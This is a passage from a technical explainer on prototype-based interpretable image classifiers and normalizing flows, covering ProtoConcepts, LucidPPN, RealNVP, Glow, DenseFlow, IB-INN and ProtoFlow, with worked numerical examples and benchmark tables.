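This did not reduce PIP-Net's accuracy much. With ConvNeXt, it classified 84.3 per cent of the CUB test photographs correctly and needed about four prototypes to explain the predicted species. But purity, like the consistency score of Huang and colleagues, is a computed proxy. A prototype that matches both brown wings and blue wings would count as pure even if a viewer saw no resemblance between them, and people would immediately understand a prototype that matches anything bright blue, although it would count as impure.

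### Many examples of one prototype

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows each prototype with several pictures instead of one, so that a viewer can look for what they have in common. Its method, ProtoConcepts, replaces each prototype vector with a ball in latent space, with centre c and radius r. Outside the ball, a patch's similarity score depends on its distance from c as usual. Inside it, the score stays constant at its value on the edge. All training patches inside the ball therefore match equally well, and the method can display any of them without first moving the prototype onto one.

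Two changes to the training objective make the balls useful. The first pulls several prototypes of the correct class towards each training image, so that each ball collects more patches. ProtoPNet pulls only the closest prototype. The second penalises large radii, because a large ball would contain patches with little in common. Some balls still end up empty, and the method removes them before refitting the last layer.

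If the displayed patches show a beak, a wing and a foot of the same blue, a viewer can reasonably infer that the prototype represents that colour. If the patches have nothing visible in common, the viewer learns that the prototype is hard to interpret, which a single well-chosen patch would have hidden. But showing more patches does not change what the encoder treats as similar. Several features may also vary together, so ten red heads of the same shape don't reveal whether the colour or the shape produced the match.

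Ma and colleagues added the balls to ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool, and accuracy on CUB remained similar. Accuracy does not measure whether people identify the common feature correctly.

### Separating colour from shape

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) uses one network branch for shape and texture and another for colour. The first receives a greyscale version of the photograph. The second receives a colour version reduced to 28 × 28 pixels and processes each pixel separately, so it cannot detect shapes. Each branch produces a similarity map for every prototype, with values between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two maps position by position, takes the highest product for each prototype, and averages these products over the parts of a class. A head with the right shape but the wrong colour might score 0.9 in the first branch and 0.2 in the second, which gives a product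 of 0.18.

Pach and colleagues also use masks from PDiscoNet, a network that learns to divide objects into parts from class labels alone. The masks tie each prototype to one part, so the same prototype number might stand for the head in every species. To show a prototype, they display five grey patches, a bar with the matching colours, and five patches in colour. A viewer can compare the heads of two species and see whether they differ in colour or in shape and texture.

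The grey branch never receives any hue, so this separation does not depend on an estimate made after training, as the importance scores of 2020 do. The branch does receive brightness, so it can still distinguish a black neck from a white one. It also mixes shape and texture, so a viewer can't tell which of the two produced a match. On Stanford Cars, the method showed that colour was unimportant, as expected, since manufacturers sell the same model in many colours.

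Pach and colleagues tested their explanations on people and report that participants identified the correct class more accurately with LucidPPN's explanations than with PIP-Net's. The improvement may not come only from separating colour, because LucidPPN's display differs from PIP-Net's in several ways, including a drawing of a bird that shows where each part is.

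## How does a normalizing flow map an image to a code and back?

A normalizing flow is an encoder that can be run backwards to turn a code into an image. Its inverse is exact, whereas a decoder only approximates the inverse of an encoder. For the flow to be invertible, no layer can discard information. In a basic flow, the code has as many numbers as the image, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

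The 2019 review *Normalizing Flows* defines a flow as a sequence of invertible, differentiable maps between a simple probability distribution and a complex one. The complex distribution describes the images, and the simple one, usually a Gaussian (bell curve) in many dimensions, describes the codes.

### Conservation of probability

Suppose that an image had a single pixel with value x, and that the flow f mapped it to the code z = f(x). A very narrow interval of width dx around x would land on an interval of width |f′(x)| dx around z. The map moves the points but neither adds nor removes any, so both intervals contain the same probability:

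p_X(x) dx = p_Z(f(x)) · |f′(x)| dx.

Dividing by dx gives the density of x. If f(x) = 2x and the codes are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with a density of 0.5, then the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a density of 1.

For an image with D values, the interval becomes a tiny cube, which the flow turns into a tilted box. The factor by which its volume changes is |det J(x)|, where J is the Jacobian, a D × D matrix of the rates at which each number in the code changes with each pixel value. Taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

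log p_X(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Training adjusts f to maximise the average of this sum over the training images. With the first term alone, training would squeeze all images together at the peak of the Gaussian. The second term penalises this, because squeezing shrinks volumes. For example, halving every number in the code of a CIFAR-10 photograph lowers the log-determinant by 3,072 × log 2, or about 2,129.

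The determinant is also the main practical obstacle. The Jacobian for a CIFAR-10 photograph has 9.4 million entries, and the work of computing a general matrix's determinant grows with the cube of its width. Training would therefore take tens of billions of operations for every layer and every image. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) avoids this with layers whose Jacobian is triangular, meaning that all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. The determinants of successive layers multiply, so their logarithms add.

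### One coupling layer, with numbers

Their building block is the affine coupling layer. It divides its input into two parts, copies the first, and rescales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁).

For example, an input could have two numbers, with s(x₁) = 0.5·x₁ and t(x₁) = x₁². For the point (1, 2), the first number stays at 1. The second becomes 2 · exp(0.5) + 1, or about 4.30, so the code is (1, 4.30).

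The Jacobian at this point is

| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on z₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on z₂ | 3.65 | 1.65 |

The top-right entry is zero because z₁ does not depend on x₂. The determinant is therefore 1 × 1.65, and its logarithm is exactly 0.5, the value of s(1). Only the 3.65 entry involves the slopes of s and t, and it does not affect the determinant.

To go back, the layer reads x₁ = 1 directly from the code, computes s(1) = 0.5 and t(1) = 1 again, and undoes the shift and the scaling:

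x₂ = (z₂ − t(z₁)) · exp(−s(z₁)) = 2 · exp(0.5) · exp(−0.5) = 2.

The result is exactly 2 if z₂ is not rounded. The calculation never inverted s or t, and it could not have inverted t, because x₁² is 1 for both x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. Inverting the layer only requires evaluating both functions forwards, which is possible because the layer's output contains the first part of the input unchanged. The scaling is always reversible because an exponential is never zero.

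In a real flow, s and t are deep convolutional networks. They can even contain rectifiers and other layers that discard information.

### RealNVP and Glow

A single coupling layer is a weak transformation, because it leaves part of the input unchanged and only rescales and shifts the rest. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) describes this as a trade-off for fast computation in both directions, and notes that stacking many layers makes up for it.

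RealNVP, the flow of Dinh and colleagues, swaps the two parts from layer to layer, so each layer changes the numbers that the previous one copied. The first layers split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern. A squeezing step then turns each 2 × 2 block of positions into one position with four times as many channels, and the following layers split the channels in half. At intervals, half of the numbers skip the remaining layers and go straight into the code, which reduces computation without losing information. Inverting the layers from last to first maps the code back to the image.

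Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, replaced the fixed reordering of channels between coupling layers with a learned one. At every grid position, a 1 × 1 convolution multiplies the c channel values by the same c × c matrix W. A permutation is the special case in which every row and column of W has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. On a grid of height h and width w, the log-determinant of this step is

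h · w · log |det W|.

For a 16 × 16 grid with 12 channels, the log-determinant of the mixing step is 256 times that of the 12 × 12 matrix W, which is easy to compute. The design doesn't guarantee that W stays invertible, but a non-invertible W would have a determinant of zero and make the log-likelihood minus infinity, so training discourages such matrices. In Glow's tests on CIFAR-10, the learned mixing fitted the images better than reversing the channels or shuffling them in a fixed random order, and added about 7 per cent to the running time.

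The usual measure of fit is bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log p_X(x) / (D · log 2),

with natural logarithms and pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. Pixel values are whole numbers, while a flow describes continuous ones, so the designers add a little random noise to each value first. The result measures how many bits per pixel value an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need. Storing the raw values takes eight.

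| Flow | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | 3.49 | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow | 3.35 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| DenseFlow | 2.98 | 3.63 | 3.35 |

Small differences in this measure correspond to large ones in probability. Glow's advantage of 0.14 over RealNVP on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 430 bits per image.

### DenseFlow adds random numbers to the code

*Densely connected normalizing flows* (Grcić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2021) introduced DenseFlow, the third flow in the table, to remove a limit on the width of a flow. An ordinary network can expand three colour channels into hundreds of features, but an invertible layer has to output as many numbers as it receives. *Augmented Normalizing Flows* (2020) had already relaxed this limit by attaching random numbers to the input image and modelling the image and the noise together. DenseFlow attaches more noise at many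 points through the network.

If z is the output of one group of layers, the next group receives

[z, σ · e + μ],

where e is fresh Gaussian noise and a network computes μ and σ from the outputs of earlier groups. In the version that produced the figures above, each addition contributes ten channels. The first of its three blocks adds noise five times, so 50 noise channels join an image that started with three.

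Suppose z is the single number 4.30, μ is 1 and σ is 0.5. The next group receives (4.30, 1.10) if e is 0.2 and (4.30, 0.50) if e is −1. Later layers mix the two numbers, so the same image can produce final codes that differ in every position. On the way back, the flow recovers the pair and drops the second number, which leaves 4.30 in both cases.

An image therefore has many possible codes, all of which decode to that image. Decoding a point in latent space gives one definite image, but encoding that image again draws new noise and generally leads to a different point. *SurVAE Flows* (2020) accordingly classifies such a step as a surjection, a map that reaches every possible output but may reach the same one from several inputs. This matters for ProtoFlow, the prototype network of Carmichael and colleagues, which uses DenseFlow as its encoder and which they call exactly invertible. ProtoFlow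 can recover an image exactly from its code, but it can recover a code from the decoded image only if the noise is also kept.

The noise also means that the likelihood is no longer exact. The flow gives a density p(z, e) for z and the noise together, and the density of z alone is the average of p(z, e) / p(e) over all possible noise. Grcić and colleagues estimate a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(z) ≥ average over e of [log p(z, e) − log p(e)].

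The bound holds because the average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The two sides are equal only if the ratio is the same for every draw of noise. The team used one draw per image in training and 200 or 1,000 in evaluation. They report that a single draw is already accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 bits per dimension for one image. This spread is small for measuring fit, though it comes to about 31 bits for a whole CIFAR-10 photograph.

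DenseFlow's improvement came mainly from a stronger network inside the coupling layers, which combines dense convolutions with self-attention, rather than from the added noise. In a smaller version tested on CIFAR-10, this network lowered the score from 3.42 to 3.14 bits per dimension without any noise. Adding noise with Glow's layers lowered it from 3.42 to 3.37, and the two changes together reached 3.07. DenseFlow also took less computation to train than VFlow, an earlier flow that adds noise only at the input. To reach the same 2.98 on CIFAR-10, DenseFlow trained for 250 hours on one graphics processor, while VFlow trained for about 500 hours on 16.

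### From a flow to a classifier

An ordinary encoder can learn to ignore lighting and pose, but a flow has to keep them in the code, or it could not restore the image. To classify with a flow, one therefore gives each class its own region of latent space. A separate density for each class y, written p_Z(z | y), replaces the single Gaussian. In the simplest case, this is a Gaussian with its own mean and spread. The density of an image within a class is then

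p_X(x | y) = p_Z(f(x) | y) · |det J(x)|.

Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities. If p(y) is the frequency of class y, then

p(y | x) = p(y) · p_X(x | y) / Σ_c p(c) · p_X(x | c).

The determinant depends on the image but not on the class, so it is the same factor in the numerator and in every term of the sum, and it cancels:

p(y | x) = p(y) · p_Z(f(x) | y) / Σ_c p(c) · p_Z(f(x) | c).

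The two-number example can serve as a classifier if class A has its mean at (1, 4), class B has its mean at (1, 5), and the classes are equally common and each have a spread of 1. The code (1, 4.30) is closer to A's mean, which makes A about 1.22 times as likely as B and gives it a probability of 55 per cent. Multiplying both densities by the determinant, 1.65, would not change this probability.

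Because the determinant cancels, classification does not require computing it. But the cancellation also means that a loss based only on class probabilities does not train the flow to give real images a high density. Suppose that the flow added 100 to the first number of every code. The determinant would stay the same, and A would still have a probability of 55 per cent, since the two classes differ only in the second number. The log-density of the image would fall by 100²/2, or 5,000, but the classification loss would not penalize the shift.

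Carmichael and colleagues list results for IB-INN, a flow-based classifier from 2020. When trained only for classification, it was 91.28 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 but needed 17.3 bits per dimension to encode the images, more than twice the 8 bits needed to store the raw pixels. It was therefore a worse model of images than one that treats every pixel value as equally likely.

### Why likelihood alone makes a poor classifier

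Training on likelihood alone causes the opposite problem. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain it by splitting the loss for an image and its label into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

For a model that gives ten classes equal probability, the second part is log 10, or 3.3 bits. The first part is more than 10,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Learning the classes perfectly would therefore improve the score by only about 0.001 bits per dimension. Modeling grass or sky slightly better might improve it far more.

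Fetaya and colleagues tested this with a version of Glow that has one Gaussian per class, and trained it in three ways. The first used only the likelihood. The second added a classification loss at full weight and divided the image's log-likelihood by the number of pixel values to make the two terms similar in size. The third, called a split prior, reserved a small part of the code for telling the classes apart and gave the classification loss extra weight there. This left most of the code free to describe the rest of the image.

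| Training | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9 | 0.95 | 56.8 | 3.47 |
| With classification loss | 99.0 | 1.10 | 83.2 | 3.54 |
| Split prior | 99.3 | 1.00 | 84.0 | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the classification loss raised accuracy by 26 points and worsened the fit by only 0.07 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues consider that loss of fit significant because accuracy was still far below that of ordinary classifiers. Likelihood alone did much better on MNIST because knowing the digit helps a lot in predicting the pixels. Photographs that all show a cat can still differ in almost every other way. Like DenseFlow, this version of Glow received extra channels of noise, so its bits per dimension are not exactly comparable with those of other flows.

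### Three other flow-based classifiers

Carmichael and colleagues describe two further predecessors, semi-conditional flows (2019) and FlowGMM (2020), as similar in approach, but with other flows and an extension to semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the images have labels. A generative classifier suits this task because it also assigns a density to an image whose class is unknown:

p_X(x) = Σ_y p(y) · p_X(x | y).

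Unlabelled images can therefore help shape the flow and the class densities. FlowGMM also has a consistency term. FlowGMM predicts a class for one altered copy of an image, then trains the flow to give a second altered copy a high density under that class.

IB-INN changes the training objective instead. It uses the information bottleneck, a principle for balancing what a code retains about the class against what it retains about the rest of the input. A weight, written γ in the CIFAR results and β in those for ImageNet, sets the balance, and higher values favour classification. These are the published CIFAR-10 results:

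| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fetaya and colleagues, split prior | 84.0 | 3.53 |
| FlowGMM | 88.44 | – |
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 89.73 | 5.25 |
| IB-INN, classification only | 91.28 | 17.3 |

IB-INN's accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points when it no longer models the images at all. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rises more, from 57.43 to 66.22 per cent, while the score worsens from 4.93 to 18.4 bits per dimension. Keeping a good model of the images thus seems to reduce accuracy more when the classification task is harder. The comparison between different classifiers is less certain, because they also differ in the underlying flow and in how they were trained.

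### The ImageNet results that nobody could repeat

IB-INN's most impressive results were on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much more varied photographs than CIFAR-10. If they hold, a flow can model such photographs and classify them about as well as a flow trained only to classify. Carmichael and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with the published code.

| β | Reproduced accuracy (%) | Reported accuracy (%) |
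|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.30 | 67.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.73 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 73.69 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 74.59 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 75.54 |
| 32 | 36.81 | 76.18 |
| Classification only | 74.40 | 76.27 |

Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, so the reproduced accuracy of the model with β = 8 was close to chance. Training it for ten more passes with the published script did not raise its accuracy above 1 per cent. Carmichael and colleagues did not train the other models further because of the cost. They add that someone reported the problem on the code's public page in 2021 but got no solution, and that a 2022 master's thesis at the University of Twente also failed to reproduce the accuracies.

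As β increases, accuracy drops from 25 per cent to almost zero and then recovers to 37 per cent. If the method itself were at fault, one would expect accuracy to rise steadily with β. This looks more like a fault in the published files, or a mismatch between them and the code, than a limit on what such a flow can do. The original figures may therefore be correct, but they remain unconfirmed for every model that was also meant to describe images. Only the model trained purely to classify came close to its reported accuracy, and it is of little use for drawing prototypes.

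The thesis also reports that images decoded from points between two codes were very noisy. Carmichael and colleagues chose DenseFlow over IB-INN as the basis for ProtoFlow. DenseFlow's published models accept images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Flows had long scaled poorly to large and complex image collections, but *The Coupling Within* (2026) reports that TarFlow, a recent flow based on transformers, has changed this.

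## How does ProtoFlow learn prototypes that can be inverted?

ProtoFlow uses DenseFlow, an invertible normalizing flow, as its encoder and represents each prototype as a Gaussian in the flow's latent space. Running the flow in reverse can therefore turn a prototype into images. Earlier networks either lacked an invertible encoder or learned prototypes that did not decode to readable images.

### Earlier prototypes without a usable inverse

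*Extending explainability of generative classifiers with prototypical parts* (Peters, 2022) introduced ProtINN, which divides each image into segments, encodes the segments with a pretrained invertible network and clusters the codes to obtain prototypes. To classify a new image, ProtINN measures how similar each segment is to each prototype, and a single linear layer converts the similarities into class scores. Peters tested ProtINN on ImageNet and reported some loss of accuracy.

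An invertible network can decode any prototype, but according to Carmichael and colleagues, ProtINN's decoded prototypes looked like noise, so Peters displayed nearest neighbours from the data instead. The encoder may be part of the cause, because it was IB-INN, the flow whose reported ImageNet accuracy Peters could not reproduce. Averaging codes may also contribute. If codes follow a Gaussian in thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them lie at about the same distance from its centre, but the average of 100 unrelated codes lies only a tenth as far away. Codes in one cluster are related, so their average stays farther from the centre than that, but it can still land where the flow encoded no image during training. The flow can invert such a point exactly, but its training does not ensure that the result looks like a photograph.

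Other designers kept an ordinary encoder and gave each prototype a width as well as a position. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a Gaussian prototype with a large covariance still responds to a code far from its mean, while one with a very small covariance responds only to a nearly exact match. In one dimension, a code 2 units from the mean has a density of 0.12 if the Gaussian's standard deviation is 2, but only 0.0003 if it is 0.5.

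Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling for Interpretable Image Classification*, applied this to part prototypes. Their network, MGProto, has about ten Gaussians per class and scores a class by

p(x | c) = Σₘ πₘ · (highest density of any latent patch of x under prototype m).

The weights πₘ of a class sum to 1, and each prototype contributes only to the score of its own class, p(x | c). Bayes' rule then turns these scores into class probabilities. Wang and colleagues call p(x | c) the density of the image within the class, but this is a loose use of the term because the score depends only on the best-matching patches and would stay the same if the other latent patches changed a little.

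MGProto fits its Gaussians by expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first calculates each prototype's share of the responsibility for each latent patch, and the second refits the prototypes to the patches they are responsible for. One batch contains too few images of a class for this, so MGProto stores patches from earlier batches. It keeps only the patches from each image that are nearest to the class's prototypes. A penalty in the second step discourages duplicate prototypes. For two prototypes with means μ₁ and μ₂, the penalty is proportional to exp(−‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

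MGProto shows a prototype by displaying the training patch nearest to its mean, so a viewer sees one example from the middle of the distribution but not how wide the distribution is. *A differentiable Gaussian Prototype Layer for explainable Segmentation* (2023) describes a similar method for labelling regions of an image, in which each prototype is a mixture component paired with a training patch.

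### Ten Gaussians per class

Carmichael and colleagues start from DenseFlow models already trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. ProtoFlow replaces DenseFlow's single latent distribution for all images with a Gaussian mixture for each class, and each of the mixture's K components is a prototype. In the experiments K is usually 10, which gives 100 prototypes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

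A prototype consists of a mean μ, a variance for every number in the code, and a weight. The code of a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers plus those from DenseFlow's added noise, so each prototype has more than 6,000 adjustable values. Each prototype represents an entire image, unlike MGProto's prototypes, which represent parts of images.

The density of a code z within class c is

p(z | c) = Σₖ w_ck · N(z; μ_ck, σ²_ck),

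where N is the Gaussian density and w_ck is the weight of the class's k-th prototype. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class c for an image x, p(c | x), is that class's share of the summed densities of all classes. The flow's determinant cancels, as in other flow-based classifiers.

Suppose codes are single numbers and there are two classes with two prototypes each. Class A has prototypes centred at 0 and 4, and class B at 2 and 6. All variances are 1 and all weights are equal. This table shows each prototype's density at a code of 0.5, as a fraction of its peak density.

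| Prototype | Distance from 0.5 | exp(−distance² / 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A, centred at 0 | 0.5 | 0.8825 |
| A, centred at 4 | 3.5 | 0.0022 |
| B, centred at 2 | 1.5 | 0.3247 |
| B, centred at 6 | 5.5 | 0.0000003 |

The weights and peak heights are the same for every prototype, so they cancel. Class A has a total of 0.8847 and class B has 0.3247, so the probability of class A is 0.8847 / (0.8847 + 0.3247), or about 0.73.

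Class A is also the most probable class at a code of 4, with a probability of 0.79, but at 2 its probability is only 0.21. A single Gaussian for class A would have its mean at 2, where class B has a prototype. Several Gaussians let a class occupy separate regions. This should help with a class such as aeroplanes, which are photographed both in the air and on the ground. Fetaya and colleagues' version of Glow had only one Gaussian per class.

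The prototype at 0 supplies 99.8 per cent of class A's density in this example. ProtoPNet adds up logarithmic scores, so its total for a species depends on all ten prototypes. ProtoFlow adds up densities, which fall quickly with distance, so usually only the closest prototype of a class matters. Showing one prototype for the predicted class can therefore explain nearly all of that class's score, but a reader still needs the best prototypes of the other classes to see why they scored lower.

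When a code has thousands of numbers, the probabilities tend to be more extreme than 0.73. If all variances are 1 and a code's squared distance to one prototype is only 0.01 per number smaller than its squared distance to another, the difference over 3,072 numbers is 30.72. Half of that goes into the exponent, so the first prototype's density is about 4.7 million times as high. A high probability also doesn't mean that the image resembles the prototype. In the one-dimensional example, a code of −10 is assigned to class A with near certainty, because B's prototypes are even farther away. If the flow has learned a good model of the images, the low density at −10 would show that the image is unlike any training image of either class.

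### What training rewards

The published objective has three terms:

L = L_CE + λ_CR · L_CR + λ_DIV · L_DIV.

The first, L_CE, is the cross-entropy, −log p(c | x), where c is the correct class. For the code in the example, it is 0.31 if A is correct. It would fall if the code moved towards 0, or if a nearby prototype of A moved closer to the code.

The second is FlowGMM's consistency term. For two altered copies of an image, x′ and x″, it is the negative log-likelihood of x′ under the class c″ that ProtoFlow predicts for x″:

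L_CR = −log p(f(x′) | c″) − log |det J(x′)|.

If ProtoFlow classifies x″ as a bird, x′ should have a high density under the bird mixture. The alterations include mirroring, rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 4 per cent and slight shearing, none of which should change the image's class.

Carmichael and colleagues describe this term as a penalty for predicting different classes for the two copies. But it also applies when the predictions agree, because it decreases only as the density of x′ increases. It therefore trains the flow to assign high density to altered images as well as to classify them consistently.

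ProtoFlow inherits the use of the predicted class from FlowGMM, which also had to learn from images without labels, although every training image in ProtoFlow's experiments has a label. When a prediction is wrong, the consistency term pulls x′ towards the wrong mixture, but the cross-entropy counteracts this. The weight of the consistency term also grows gradually over the first 50 of 150 passes through the training data, so it has little effect while most predictions are still poor.

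The published formula omits a fourth term. In the supplement, Carmichael and colleagues state that all their main results also used a likelihood loss, which raises DenseFlow's lower bound on the density of each image under its own class. Training with only the three terms above would produce a somewhat different model.

### Keeping the prototypes of a class apart

The cross-entropy doesn't prevent all ten prototypes of a class from settling in the same place. The diversity term, L_DIV, discourages this with a modified form of the squared Hellinger distance, which is 1 minus the overlap between two distributions. The overlap of two densities p and q is the integral of √(p·q), which equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are never both nonzero at the same point.

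In a space with thousands of dimensions, this distance is almost always 1. Take two Gaussians with unit variances whose means differ by 0.5 in every number. In one dimension their overlap is

exp(−0.5² / 8) ≈ 0.969,

so they are hard to tell apart. With independent numbers the overlaps multiply, and 0.969 multiplied by itself 3,072 times is about 2 × 10⁻⁴². A computer rounds the resulting distance to exactly 1. Moving the means slightly would not change it, so the gradient is practically zero and training has no indication of how to separate the prototypes further.

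ProtoFlow rescales the distance by the dimension d of the latent space:

modified distance = 1 − overlap^(1/d).

The published formula is written in terms of determinants and means, but is equivalent. Because ProtoFlow gives each number in the code its own variance and ignores correlations, the overlap is a product of d factors, and its d-th root is their geometric mean. In the example, taking the root brings the overlap back to 0.969 and the distance to 0.031, and this distance changes noticeably when the means move. L_DIV is the negative average of the distance over the 45 pairs of prototypes in each class, so reducing the loss pushes a class's prototypes apart.

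MGProto's penalty, exp(−‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²), is almost zero at a squared distance of 10, so it only affects near duplicates. The rescaled distance keeps pushing prototypes apart even when they are already well separated. But both terms measure separation in latent space, and a flow's latent space also encodes backgrounds and lighting, so two bird prototypes could satisfy the diversity term by differing mainly in the colour of the sky.

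*ProtoGMVAE*, which uses a variational autoencoder instead of a flow, argues that earlier prototype networks with variational autoencoders needed extra constraints for diversity because they did not represent the distribution of the training images properly. Its prototypes are the components of a Gaussian mixture that approximates this distribution. A decoder maps them to images, but it does not provide the exact inverse that ProtoFlow has.

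### Starting the mixtures and pruning them

ProtoFlow can start each class's ten means at the centres of K-means clusters. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose sooner with this method than with random starting positions, but the final accuracy was the same.

ProtINN also used clustering, but its encoder was already fixed. ProtoFlow keeps training the flow and the mixtures together by gradient descent, so the codes and the prototypes can move towards each other. Carmichael and colleagues also tried fitting the mixtures by EM, as MGProto does, and found that gradient descent led to better classification.

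During training, ProtoFlow draws DenseFlow's noise once per image. At test time, it averages its results over 100 draws and over five altered copies of the image, so each reported prediction is based on distances from many codes rather than one.

After training, ProtoFlow can discard the prototypes with the lowest weights. It chooses the cut-off with Otsu's method, which is used in image processing to separate dark pixels from light ones. The method tries every possible threshold and picks the one that leaves the least variance within the two resulting groups. If most weights were near 0.05 and the rest near 0.5, the cut-off would fall between them, and ProtoFlow would remove every prototype with a weight near 0.05. Carmichael and colleagues consider the method suitable because the learned weights typically form a low group and a high group.

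A low weight is a less direct sign that a prototype is unimportant in ProtoFlow than in an ordinary mixture, where EM sets each weight to the share of the data that the component accounts for. ProtoFlow keeps the raw weights of a class at a total squared length of 1 and passes them through a softmax. Taken literally, this means that no prototype can have more than about 4.1 times the mixture weight of another prototype of its class. A difference in distance of less than 0.001 per number, in a code of 3,072 numbers, is enough to cancel that advantage. A prototype with a low weight can therefore still be the best match for some images, and only testing the model after pruning can show whether the prototype was needed.

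### Two pictures of one prototype

ProtoFlow's interpretation map h is the inverse of the flow, f⁻¹. ProtoFlow does not use this inverse to classify images, but the trained encoder fully determines it. By contrast, a decoder depends on its own training, and ProtoPNet's rectangles depend on a chosen threshold. ProtoFlow also does not need to project prototypes onto training images, so their means can stay where training placed them.

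One picture of a prototype is its inverted mean, f⁻¹(μ). This is a single image, comparable to the decoded prototypes of Li and colleagues.

The other is a set of inverted samples. For each sample, ProtoFlow draws a code from the prototype's Gaussian,

z = μ + σ · e,

where e is a list of random numbers from a standard Gaussian, and computes f⁻¹(z). The samples show what the prototype allows to vary. For a blue jay, the example that Carmichael and colleagues use, samples that were all blue but varied in shape would suggest that the prototype represents the colour. ProtoConcepts also shows several pictures for each prototype, but it can only choose among patches of training photographs, while ProtoFlow can generate images that are in no dataset.

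The mean and the samples may look very different, because in a space with so many dimensions hardly any sample is close to the mean. With 3,072 dimensions and unit variances, a typical sample is √3072, or about 55, units away from it. This happens because the region around the mean, although it has the highest density, is very small compared with the space farther out. The mean is therefore an unusual code, as a cluster centre was in ProtINN. If the Gaussian fits well, photographs that belong to the prototype probably have codes about as far from the mean as the samples are.

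Carmichael and colleagues can also sample from a truncated Gaussian, which excludes codes beyond a chosen number of standard deviations. Researchers introduced this technique for generative adversarial networks to avoid unlikely draws that produce poor images, but it somewhat reduces variety. If the limit applies to each number in the code separately, as in the original technique, setting it to one standard deviation reduces the typical distance from 55 to about 30. The samples then come from a central part of the prototype that real images may rarely occupy.

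The inverse gives the exact image for each latent code, but that image may not look like anything recognizable. Every point in the latent space has an inverse, including points far from the code of any photograph. A noisy sample would accurately show a region that training left without meaningful content. A decoder trained on real photographs could hide such a region by producing a plausible image.

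### Back to patches for the parts

ProtoFlow can also mark which parts of an image match a prototype, but the inverse plays no role in this. Every number in the code can depend on every pixel, so there is no latent patch to invert and no small receptive field to display. Carmichael and colleagues instead estimate the importance of each part by adding it to an otherwise neutral image:

1. Average all the training images pixel by pixel. The result is a blurred image without a recognisable object.
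2. Cut a patch of 4 × 4 pixels out of the query image and paste it into the same place in the average image.
3. Encode this composite and calculate the density of its code under the chosen prototype's Gaussian.
4. Write that density into the corresponding 4 × 4 patch of the heat map.
5. Start again from the unaltered average image with the next patch, until the map is complete.

If the patches do not overlap, a 32 × 32 image has 64 of them, and the map requires 64 passes through the flow for each draw of noise. The display then highlights the top 5 per cent of pixels, the same share as in ProtoPNet, which for this image is 51 pixels, or just over three patches. The complete explanation shows the query, its highlighted part, the inverted mean of the best prototype, and the part of a dataset image that is most likely under that prototype. At the level of parts, the viewer therefore still compares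 the query with a piece of a real photograph.

The map treats patches as if they contributed independently. A beak might count as evidence for a bird only when it is attached to a head, and a single patch on a blurred background cannot show that. These composite images also look unlike anything in the training data, so the flow may encode them unpredictably.

Another difficulty is that the heat map leaves out the determinant. The determinant cancels in classification because ProtoFlow compares different classes for the same image. The heat map, however, compares different composites under the same prototype, and each composite has its own determinant. The map therefore ranks patches by the density of their codes, and this order may differ from the order of the images' own densities. A patch can also score highly because it raises the density under every prototype, so the map can highlight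 a patch that doesn't favour any class.

Carmichael and colleagues describe the method as approximate and post hoc, like ProtoPNet's, and warn that with a receptive field covering the full image, assigning particular pixels to a prototype would be wrong. They claim exact inversion only for whole-image prototypes.

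## What do inverted prototypes reveal, and what do they cost?

ProtoFlow, the prototype network with an invertible encoder, classified 91.54 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. The other prototype networks in the comparison by Carmichael and colleagues scored about 85 per cent. ProtoFlow did much worse on finer distinctions, such as dog breeds or bird species. This table adds the best ordinary classifier the team lists for each dataset.

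| Dataset | Width of image | ProtoFlow's accuracy | Best ordinary classifier | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 99.36 | – | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 91.54 | 99.50 | 3.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 69.80 | 96.08 | 5.03 |
| Flowers-102 | 64 | 59.80 | 99.76 | 13.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 64 | 53.58 | 99.2 | 4.89 |

On Flowers-102 and Oxford-IIIT Pet, the ordinary classifiers received larger images than ProtoFlow, so those gaps of 40 and 46 points are partly due to resolution.

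### Where the lead on CIFAR-10 comes from

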